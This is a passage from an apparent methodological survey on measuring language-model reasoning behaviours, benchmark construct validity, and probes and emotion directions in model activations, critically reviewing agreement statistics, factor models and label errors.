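Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, took four behaviours from human problem solving, partly because these are easy to identify in a model's output: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the goal). *AALC* (2025) uses the same list but replaces backward chaining with enumeration, which suits its maths problems better. *Critique-GRPO* extends the list to six behaviours, including summarising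 progress.

The definitions have changed along with the list. Gandhi and colleagues define backtracking as revising an approach after detecting an error. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) credits them with its definition, but also counts returning to an earlier stage to explore an alternative. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it as switching to a new approach. Line 4 of the invented trace corrects the total but keeps the method, so it fits the first two definitions better than the third. Two papers can therefore report different rates of backtracking for the same traces even if neither has made a mistake.

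Chen and colleagues drew on formal logic, education theory and cognitive psychology to define 17 categories in five groups. Some differences appeared only in the individual categories. For example, correct and incorrect traces did not differ significantly in their total number of suggestions, but did differ in their use of guesses and analogies.

Huang and colleagues read 48 traces of models writing and fixing code and derived six categories from them, rather than starting from a list. One category is diagnosis, which means explaining a failure or finding the faulty code. Diagnosis made up 46.1% of segments in bug fixing and none in code writing, while verification made up 4.8% in bug fixing and 34.3% in code writing. Diagnosis doesn't clearly fit any of the four behaviours from human problem solving, so an annotator who used only those four would miss much of the reasoning in the bug-fixing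 traces.

However, categories built from one set of data may not fit another. To keep the work manageable, Huang and colleagues applied the final codebook only to traces of up to 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's median trace was longer than that on two of their three benchmarks, so they probably left out most of its traces on those two.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people can't define every reasoning behaviour in advance, so they looked for recurring patterns in a model's activations instead. They still needed names for the patterns, so they had GPT-5 sort sentences into reflection, backtracking and "other".

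### Agreement between people and judges

| Study | Unit and labels | Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozeki and colleagues, reasoning model | Whole trace, four styles | Two people | 0.29, rising to 0.48 |
| Ozeki and colleagues, non-reasoning model | Whole trace, four styles | Two people | 0.15, rising to 0.19 |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 92 segments, six categories | Three people | 0.79 |
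| Huang and colleagues, main sample | 3,943 segments, six categories | Two people | 0.57 |
| Chen and colleagues | Steps, 17 categories | Judge and experts | 0.81 pooled, 0.59 averaged over categories |

Ozeki and colleagues had two coders classify 34 traces from each of two related Qwen3 models as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined reasoning. Formal reasoning relies on logical rules, and everyday reasoning on what people would ordinarily take a sentence to mean. In one trace, the model rejected the inference from a duty to recycle a bottle to a duty to recycle it or burn it. The trace mentioned the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but the model did not apply it because burning plastic is harmful and nobody had suggested it. One coder classified the trace as everyday reasoning and the other as mixed.

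The coders also flagged whether each trace contained explicit logical language, everyday cues or statements of uncertainty. When Ozeki and colleagues used a fixed rule to turn these flags into new labels, agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model but barely changed for the non-reasoning model. They conclude that coders saw the same signals in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently, while the non-reasoning model's traces were more ambiguous.

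That explanation is plausible, but the new labels also measure something easier to detect, because they depend on whether phrases such as "in logic" appear. This makes them more like the keyword scheme. With only 34 traces, each kappa probably has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A small check can make a codebook look more reliable than it is. In Huang and colleagues' study, agreement between coders was 0.79 on eight traces and 0.57 on the next 104. The two figures come from different versions of kappa and different numbers of coders, but Huang and colleagues attribute the lower one to borderline cases that the codebook didn't settle.

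In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled traces in which models answered BBQ's questions about social groups. Each label records whether a behaviour appears anywhere in the trace, such as making an unsupported assumption about a group, or overthinking, which includes returning to the same answer options more than three times. Two people first labelled 12 traces, and their kappas ranged from 0 to 0.80. After refining the instructions, they relabelled the same 12 traces and agreed perfectly on every label they could score except overthinking (0.82). This doesn't show that they would agree on new traces.

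Ramineni and colleagues then compared an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, with human labels on about 100 traces. They kept six labels, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.84, and dropped "missing logic" (0.18) and "unresolved" (0.07). The judge matched the human labels for "unresolved" on 77% of traces, so raw agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. The two human labelers could agree on "unresolved" after discussion, so the low kappa may have come from the judge rather than from an unclear concept.

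Chen and colleagues improved their judge's prompt by having a model turn the judge's disagreements with experts into tips. The judge's pooled kappa of 0.81 gives most weight to common categories. The judge did worse on rare ones, such as working out why an attempt had failed. The experts had also corrected labels filled in by the software, rather than labeling from scratch, which probably made them agree with it more often.

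Other researchers check their judges less. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and their description of the method gives no figure for its agreement with people. *AALC* instructs its judge to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours and gives "Let's verify this result by..." as an example of verification. A judge with these instructions may overcount behaviours and rely on stock phrases to identify them.

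### What the labels predict

In DeepSeek-R1's traces on maths problems, Chen and colleagues found that restating and organising earlier results made up a larger share of the steps in correct traces than in incorrect ones. They report the difference as more than 4 percentage points in one place and 1.1 in another. Guesses came later in incorrect traces, on average 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may start guessing because its earlier attempts have failed, so late guessing need not be the cause of wrong answers.

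They checked their judge's results against 30 traces with expert labels. For the four behaviours most relevant to their conclusions, the judge's estimate fell within the range consistent with the expert labels. But all four ranges included zero, so the expert labels don't confirm even the direction of the differences. The patterns also changed with the model. In traces from the newer MiniMax-M2, guesses came no later in incorrect traces than in correct ones, and self-monitoring was associated with correct answers, unlike in the older models.

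Ramineni and colleagues used their labels to predict biased answers, meaning wrong answers that match a stereotype. These made up 0.72% of 125,487 answers from two Qwen3 models. Overthinking was the strongest predictor. Traces with that label averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for traces without it, but after controlling for length, the odds of a biased answer were still about 2.5 times as high.

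They also report that unsupported assumptions about groups, the behaviour closest to openly biased language, did not significantly predict biased answers. But the link was much stronger for questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, with an odds ratio 4.9 times as large, and most biased answers came from those questions. The result therefore doesn't show that open stereotyping in a trace is harmless. Overthinking also doesn't explain bias in every model, since GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed no overthinking.

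The labels can be useful even if the behaviours don't cause the bias. Ramineni and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, discarded those whose traces a judge had flagged as likely to lead to bias, and took a majority vote among the rest. For Llama 3 8B, biased answers fell from 12.4% with an ordinary majority vote to 7.4%. This method selects among finished traces, so the result can't show whether the model would have been less biased if it had overthought less.

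### Adding and removing behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours directly. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train two small models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen's traces had shown more of the four behaviours from the start. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers trained Llama on example traces and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

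| Example traces for Llama | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty, or filled with meaningless placeholders | About 30–35% |
| The behaviours, without selecting for right answers | Similar to Qwen's or better |
| The behaviours, with only wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |

In a second experiment, they sorted maths web pages by whether the behaviours appeared in them and rewrote both sets in the same format. Llama matched Qwen after further training on the pages with the behaviours but improved little after training on the others.

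This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation with accuracy, because how much the same model learned depended on the traces it was given. The placeholders show that length alone was not enough, and the second experiment shows that written maths without the behaviours was not enough either. The result with wrong answers doesn't show that the quality of the steps is unimportant, because a trace that misses the target can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible attempts.

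Every set of example traces with any of the behaviours also included backtracking, so the traces can't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have helped alone. The experiments also measured how much two 3-billion-parameter models gained from later training on one game. They don't show that adding a check to a particular trace makes its answer more likely to be right.

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often keep checking after they have reached an answer. These checks corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all by fixing the format. They corrected none of QwQ's wrong answers and made three of its right answers wrong. The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to explain the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then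 reached the right answer in 43 of the cases.

The prompt evidently had more effect than the models' own checks. But the figure alone doesn't show how many answers a second attempt without the prompt would have corrected, or how many right answers the prompt would have made wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of different kinds of reflection.

Huang and colleagues removed the second half of each trace, regardless of how its text was labeled, and had Qwen3-32B write the answer from the first half with its reasoning mode off. On code-writing tasks, accuracy was lower than with the full trace in seven of eight comparisons, but never significantly so. The largest drop was from 79.3% to 76.2%. Much of the planning and checking in the second half therefore seems to add little for these tasks, although removing it could still reduce accuracy slightly.

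### Is "reflection" a function or a turn of phrase?

A model that writes "wait, let me check" and then repeats its calculation has used the language of reflection without changing anything. Chen and colleagues object to using the single term "reflection" for checking a result, finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives and changing strategy. They label these separately and use human thought only as a source of "descriptive templates" for the text, without claiming that models think the same way. In Huang and colleagues' codebook, "verification" means that the text contains a check of a proposed solution, which they say doesn't show that the model checked it internally.

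Gandhi and colleagues go further in comparing models with people, calling their categories cognitive behaviours and saying that they mirror how experts solve problems. They also say that each behaviour can be identified by its pattern in the tokens, but one of their own observations shows why this is difficult. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried different combinations until one worked, without commenting on the failures. A keyword count would show verification disappearing, but a coder who followed the attempts could reasonably say that the model was still testing its solutions.

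Reasoning behaviors are better defined by their function than by their wording, because the same word can introduce a correction in one trace and a repetition in another. A phrase can still serve as an indicator if researchers check how often it accompanies the function. To test the judge, they could delete "wait" and "let me check" from one set of traces, insert them before ordinary calculations in another, and have the judge relabel both sets. If many labels changed, the judge would be responding to the phrases.

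## Testing whether measures of one construct agree and measures of different constructs diverge

When a judge labels a line as reflection because it contains "wait", or a questionnaire gives higher scores for agreeing, part of the score comes from the procedure instead of the construct. Researchers who have only one measure can't tell how large that part is. Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore proposed measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

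### A matrix of constructs and methods

Suppose a team measures the warmth and confidence of many models, once with a questionnaire that the models answer and once with ratings from people who read the models' ordinary replies. The table uses invented numbers to show the correlations across models, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Warmth, questionnaire | Confidence, questionnaire | Warmth, readers | Confidence, readers |
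|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Confidence, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Warmth, readers | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Confidence, readers | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for such a matrix:

1. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate 0.35.
2. That figure should be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by different methods. It is, since the latter is 0.10.
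3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method. It isn't, because warmth and confidence correlate 0.60 within each method.
4. The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern under every method. Two constructs have only one correlation between them, so this check needs at least three.

To see how much the method contributes, suppose that a share $c$ of the variance in every score comes from the construct, a share $m$ from the method, and the rest from noise. If the methods are unrelated to each other and to the constructs, and the two constructs have a correlation of $\phi$, then

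$$c = 0.35, \qquad c\phi = 0.10, \qquad c\phi + m = 0.60.$$

So $m$ is 0.50, which means the method accounts for half of the variance in the scores. The construct accounts for about a third. The correlation between the constructs is only 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29. A team that had only the questionnaire would find a correlation of 0.60 and might conclude that warm models are usually confident, but most of that correlation comes from how models answer questionnaires.

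The 0.10 is needed to determine the method's share, because 0.35 and 0.60 alone show only that it is at least 0.25, given that $\phi$ can't exceed 1. If the 0.10 had been 0.30, the method's share would have been 0.30, slightly less than the construct's, and warmth and confidence would have been almost the same construct ($\phi$ ≈ 0.86).

In real data, measures of different traits can correlate more strongly than two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated 0.10 to 0.16. The word-association test had low reliability (0.28 to 0.42), but correlations of about 0.5 between the two measures were still possible.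 The children were probably rating their general impression of each classmate.

The invented example was easy to solve because every score had the same shares, but estimating separate shares for each measure is harder. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the standard statistical model for this often fails to produce a usable answer, even on simulated data built to fit it. They instead measure each combination of construct and method with several items, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and formally test Campbell and Fiske's conditions. Their example has 18,047 students, far more than the number of independent language models available.

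Researchers also have to decide what counts as a method. A tendency to agree gets in the way of measuring warmth, but it could be the construct itself in a study of sycophancy. The methods must also differ enough. Contreras compared boldness on the new questionnaire with openness on a Big Five questionnaire, but both are self-reports, so a high correlation could have come from a shared answering style.

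### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 for safety concepts such as refusal, bias and privacy. They had no validated benchmark to use as a standard, so they compared each benchmark with all the others on the same concept.

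The researchers used the category from HELM, an earlier benchmark study, for each benchmark that had one. For the rest, they took a short phrase from the paper that introduced the benchmark and grouped similar phrases. Some groups are loose, such as "unsafe behavior", which includes sycophancy, advanced AI risks and knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions on dangerous knowledge, and the researchers scored refusals as wrong answers, so its score partly reflects caution.

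They excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the scores depended on formatting. The prompt for one of these required a one-word answer, but 52 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same capability agreed fairly consistently, but those for refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near or below zero with others in their own group. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

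The capability benchmarks did not distinguish well between capabilities, however. Excluding summarisation, benchmarks for the same capability correlated no more strongly on average than benchmarks for different capabilities. A model's rank on a "reasoning" test therefore gives little information about reasoning that its rank on a "knowledge" test wouldn't also give.

### One hidden trait or two

A correlation between total scores can hide differences in how models answer individual questions. On 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, Desai and colleagues therefore used a standard model from educational testing:

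$$P(\text{model } m \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $\theta_m$ is the model's level of a hidden trait. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version with a single $\theta$ per model and another with a separate $\theta$ for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and scored each version's predictions of them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the second trait barely improves the predictions, the two benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

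| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Adding a second trait helped less for a pair of one knowledge test and one reasoning test than for a pair of reasoning tests. This supports the finding that the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" don't separate two abilities. A second trait helped most for tests of refusal (declining harmful requests) paired with tests of over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42.

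A single $\theta$ can't represent two benchmarks that run in opposite directions, so Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before comparing them with capabilities. They don't describe doing the same for refusal and over-refusal. Part of the 0.062 could therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, which raises one score and lowers the other.

The rankings and the item-level results don't always agree. CALM, a bias benchmark, and a test of matching database records had a rank correlation of 0.57, but adding a second trait improved item-level prediction for the pair by 0.063.

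### Score format and BBQ accuracy

Desai and colleagues found a strong method effect among the bias benchmarks. Correlations between race and gender bias scores from the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. The invented matrix has the same problem. A developer who sees low scores for both racial and gender bias on one benchmark therefore has less evidence than two independent measurements would provide.

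They also used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to compare the effect of a shared concept with that of a shared scoring format. When they grouped scoring formats into just LLM judges and everything else, the regression coefficient was 0.53 for a shared format and −0.06 for a shared concept. Using a different judge model on four benchmarks made almost no difference.

The coefficients are weaker evidence of a format effect than they appear. All the judge-scored benchmarks in this comparison measured refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice test, was scored another way. Judge scoring and measuring refusal are therefore nearly the same variable. The multiple-choice refusal test did group with other multiple-choice tests, but one benchmark isn't enough to separate the effect of format from the effect of what is measured. A better design would score several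 refusal and several reasoning benchmarks in both formats.

BBQ accuracy is the share of BBQ's questions about social groups that a model answers correctly. It correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23, ignoring the direction of each correlation). One likely reason is that a model may name someone when the right answer is "unknown" either because it is stereotyping or because it is reasoning poorly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

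The 0.15 doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning. It is a difference between two averages, and would also be positive if the other bias benchmarks had little in common with each other or with anything else. Still, the result held for models released before October 2024 (0.12) and after it (0.18), as did most of the study's main findings. Scores on another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, may also reflect more than bias. Models must predict whether a described person earns more than $50,000, and the test penalises different predictions for different groups, so a model that knows more about real income inequality may score worse.

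### Latent factors and model size

Factor analysis extends the idea of a hidden trait to many benchmarks at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic latent factor model as

$$x = Lf + e.$$

For one language model, $x$ contains its scores on $p$ benchmarks and $f$ contains its levels of $k$ hidden capabilities, with $k$ smaller than $p$. The loadings in $L$ show how strongly each score depends on each capability, and $e$ is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, including noise. If two benchmarks depend only on the same capability, with standardised loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Two maths benchmarks should both have high loadings on a maths capability, and a history quiz should have a lower one.

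In practice, one factor tends to dominate. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which a single factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. They called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that such factors mostly stand for model size, which has no close equivalent in studies of people. The structured capabilities model puts size in explicitly. In slightly simplified notation,

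$$f_j = w \log n_j + u_j, \qquad x_j = Lf_j + e_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of parameters in language model $j$, $w$ shows how much each capability rises with size, and $u_j$ is the part of its capabilities that size doesn't explain. Two models with 8 billion parameters have the same first term but can differ in the second.

Kearns also transforms each score $x$ to $\log[(x - g)/(1 - x)]$, where $g$ is the score expected from guessing, to account for scores leveling off near chance and near 100%. With four answer options, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts for nearly three times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%.

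Kearns compared the approaches using 4,395 open models' scores on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in the ordinary factor model, while the three largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size. But a version with transformed scores and no information about size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, rather than the information about size.

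Adding size improved the two statistics that weigh fit against complexity (AIC and BIC), although absolute fit became slightly worse. Kearns also tested how well each method predicted the top 20% of scores on a set of questions it hadn't used to estimate the capabilities. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't account for benchmark-specific error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 sets. The structured model is a clearer way to state how size and capability relate, but the evidence that it predicts better is weak.

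### General ability and small samples

Model size explains only part of why benchmark scores correlate. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between question sets was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after removing the effect of size. Other factors, such as better training data, could also raise many scores at once.

Such a general ability can make distinct constructs look identical. Suppose every benchmark correlates 0.80 with general ability. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common would then correlate 0.80² = 0.64. If two reasoning benchmarks correlate 0.70, the raw correlations differ by only 0.06, but removing general ability leaves a correlation of (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.17 for the reasoning pair and zero for the unrelated pair. Desai and colleagues didn't make this correction but suggest it for future work. The correction would remove much of the reasoning construct if the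 estimate of general ability were based mainly on reasoning tests, because that estimate would itself contain a lot of reasoning.

The number of models also limits how precisely a correlation can be estimated. An observed correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.65 with 25 independent models, and 0.09 to 0.57 with 53. Desai and colleagues allowed for similarities between related models by resampling whole model families. Kearns's 4,395 models also amount to far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

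### How often benchmark papers supply what these tests need

A correlation between two benchmarks is hard to interpret if their developers didn't define what each one was meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So about three in five papers gave either no definition or a contested one.

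Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed to test convergence, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence of validity, a category broad enough to include using realistic tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference.

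### What a low correlation means

Before interpreting a low correlation, researchers need to rule out chance, unreliable scores and a sample of models that barely differ. Campbell and Fiske give three further explanations for why two measures might disagree: neither measures the construct, only one does, or the construct is not a single thing. The correlation alone can't show which is right. If two bias benchmarks disagree, for example, one may be badly made, or one may measure stereotyped associations and the other unequal treatment.

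Some concepts also legitimately combine parts that needn't correlate. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health. A low correlation between two of the signs doesn't make the score faulty. A safety index could likewise combine refusal and privacy even if the two were unrelated. But two benchmarks that are each meant to cover all of safety should still agree.

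Researchers can never fully establish that a measure is distinct from every other construct, because they can only test it against the constructs they included. For example, a measure of warmth shown to differ from a measure of confidence might still be measuring politeness.

A low correlation between two reliable measures, across enough models, shows that neither score can replace the other. A company that publishes only BBQ accuracy therefore tells its customers little about how the model would do on a different bias benchmark.

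## What labels on outputs can show about model internals

Different internal processes can produce the same words, so several measures of a model's text can agree without showing what happens inside the model. To study those processes, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. They usually need labelled text to interpret those numbers, so problems with the labels can affect their findings.

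### Five claims about an anxious model

Anthropic's plain-language summary of research on Claude, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, mentions that models sometimes appear anxious when they struggle with a task. The paper *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar, et al., 2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to make someone the moderator of a chat channel, but a search did not find that person. The model wrote "Oh no!" and then "This is concerning." A coder could reasonably label this passage "anxious".

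Someone who sees that label might make any of five claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. These replies sound anxious | Coders who agree, using a codebook that fits the construct | The replies are unusual for this model |
| 2. The model tends to sound anxious | A planned sample of many prompts, with a comparison | The tone comes from a hidden instruction or an assigned role |
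| 3. A probe can read anxiety from its activations | Success on new kinds of text, and better results than simpler baselines | The model makes no use of what the probe reads |
| 4. The internal pattern affects what the model writes | Steering and ablation, compared with other directions | The pattern stands for something else, such as urgency |
| 5. The model is anxious | A theory of anxiety, and evidence that the model fits it | A different theory gives a different answer |

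The moderator passage supports only the first claim. Sofroniew and colleagues found it by ranking training transcripts by how active an internal "panicked" pattern was and reading the top ones. Most of those were role-play or text the model was reading. To support the second claim, a researcher could give the model a random sample of tasks, break the tools for half of the tasks, and have coders label all the replies without knowing which tasks had broken tools. Asking the model whether it gets anxious would be a poor substitute, since self-reports often fail to predict behaviour.

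### Reading anxiety from activations

The activation for one token at one layer is a vector $h$, often several thousand numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from $h$, often a logistic regression with a weight for each number. Researchers fit the weights on labelled texts and test the probe on others. If it predicts those labels well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. When the label is anxiety, for example, that information could be about anxiety, but it could also be about the texts' words, topics or length.

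*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) on probes that succeed by exploiting superficial regularities. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose there are two possible labels, and probes of this kind are right 95% of the time on the real labels and 90% on the random ones. They can evidently memorise words, so the 95% is weak evidence about the model's internals. If the score on the random labels were 55%, memorisation would be a poor explanation for the 95%.

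A control task can't rule out that a probe relies on cues that correlate with the label. Anxious texts contain words such as "worried" more often than calm ones, so a probe could succeed on new texts by detecting vocabulary. Researchers therefore also need to know how well the text alone predicts the label.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for reasoning traces in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. GPT-5 sorted passages from the traces into eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts and doing arithmetic. Jeong and colleagues then predicted each passage's operation from three kinds of information. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

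| Information used | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the passage | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

For Qwen3-8B, the words alone accounted for four-fifths of the improvement over chance, but the remaining fifth is still informative. The probe still reached 0.919 when a passage contained vocabulary typical of a different operation, so its predictions depended more on the passage's actual operation than on stock phrases. Activations for the same word also differed depending on the operation around it.

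Jeong and colleagues then stopped the model from using earlier parts of the trace, and the pattern at the start of a passage changed. The pattern therefore depends on the preceding reasoning. The experiment didn't test whether the model needs the pattern to reason.

A story's vocabulary can convey an emotion without naming it. For example, a story about an eviction and an empty bank account sounds desperate even without the word "desperate". Barenholtz replaced a language model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging these vectors over a story discards the word order. The averages still separated 12 emotions with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, even though the stories' writer had been told not to name the emotion. Using them to identify the emotion gave the right answer 41% to 51% of the time, compared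 with 8.3% for uniform guessing.

The stories came from a replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' method because the originals weren't public. Barenholtz concludes that reading an emotion from activations can't show that language models contain anything beyond word associations, but doesn't conclude that they contain nothing more.

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test whose result is much harder to explain by vocabulary. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, increased the reading for "terrified" in the model's later layers. The rest of the message was identical, and the user sounded happy both times. The reading therefore seems to reflect the danger of the situation rather than the tone of the text.

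The same emotion patterns inside the model respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, depending on whose emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate patterns for the current speaker and the other speaker, but none specific to the assistant. A high "anxious" reading in a conversation could therefore come from the user's anxiety. Coders face the same ambiguity when they label emotion in text.

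The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions, sometimes while hiding it or talking about something else. On new dialogues, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so the new dialogues, which came from the same artificial dataset as the training dialogues, had been too easy a test. The model may still keep track of a character's mood by looking back at earlier text when needed.

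### From labels to a direction

Instead of training a classifier, researchers often subtract one average from another:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{anxious}} - \bar{h}_{\text{calm}}.$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. If activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for anxious texts and (1, 1) for calm ones, the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). To score a new text, researchers measure how far its activation lies along that direction, so only the first number affects the score in this example. A text at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the anxious average's score of 3 than to the calm average's score of 1.

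Sofroniew and colleagues made one such direction for each of 171 emotion words, including "anxious". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The direction for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average across emotions. They then removed from these directions the main ways activations vary in neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

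Errors in the labels affect the direction in different ways. Let $a$ be the share of texts labelled anxious that are really calm, and $c$ the share of texts labelled calm that are really anxious. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise typical of their true group, the measured direction is

$$(1 - a - c)(\mu_{\text{anxious}} - \mu_{\text{calm}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the true average for a group. With 10% errors in each group, the direction is 80% as long but points the same way. Systematic errors are worse. If the coders mark every text with exclamation marks as anxious, the direction will point partly towards exclamation marks.

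Sofroniew and colleagues labelled each story with the emotion word from the instruction to the writer. They checked a random sample by hand, reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions. Their "anxious" direction therefore initially measures how Claude portrays anxious characters in fiction. The coders who labelled the moderator passage may have used a different codebook, and we can compare the direction with human coding only by testing it on passages that people have labelled.

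Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, measured how much the choice of examples matters. They built directions for six emotions in three models that read both text and images, using seven sets of labelled stories and pictures. They then compared the pattern of relationships among the six directions. The typical similarity between patterns was 0.95 when different models used the same examples, and 0.66 when the same model used different examples. In one set of face photographs, fear lay closer to anger, while in most other sets it lay closer to surprise. Someone who used only that set of photographs might report that the models confuse fear with anger, when the photographs or their labels were responsible.

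A single label can also cover several different things. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) splits the texts behind an "evil" direction into four kinds, including harm for pleasure and harm in the service of an ideal. Harm for pleasure became more common early in the direction's development. The label "anxious" could likewise cover worry about the user, worry about failing, and mere hesitation.

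In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether directions from artificial English sentences match those from human-written texts in several languages, including Hindi, German and Italian. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across five models, with little difference between English and the other languages.

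Probes did much worse on individual texts. Their average accuracy was 0.39 to 0.47, which is above chance but means they mislabeled most texts. Both results can hold because averaging over many texts cancels much of the variation between them. The average activations for fearful sentences in Hindi can resemble those for fearful sentences in English even if the activations for a particular Hindi sentence are a poor guide to its emotion.

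### Steering and ablation

To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the activations while the model is writing. Steering adds some of the direction, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

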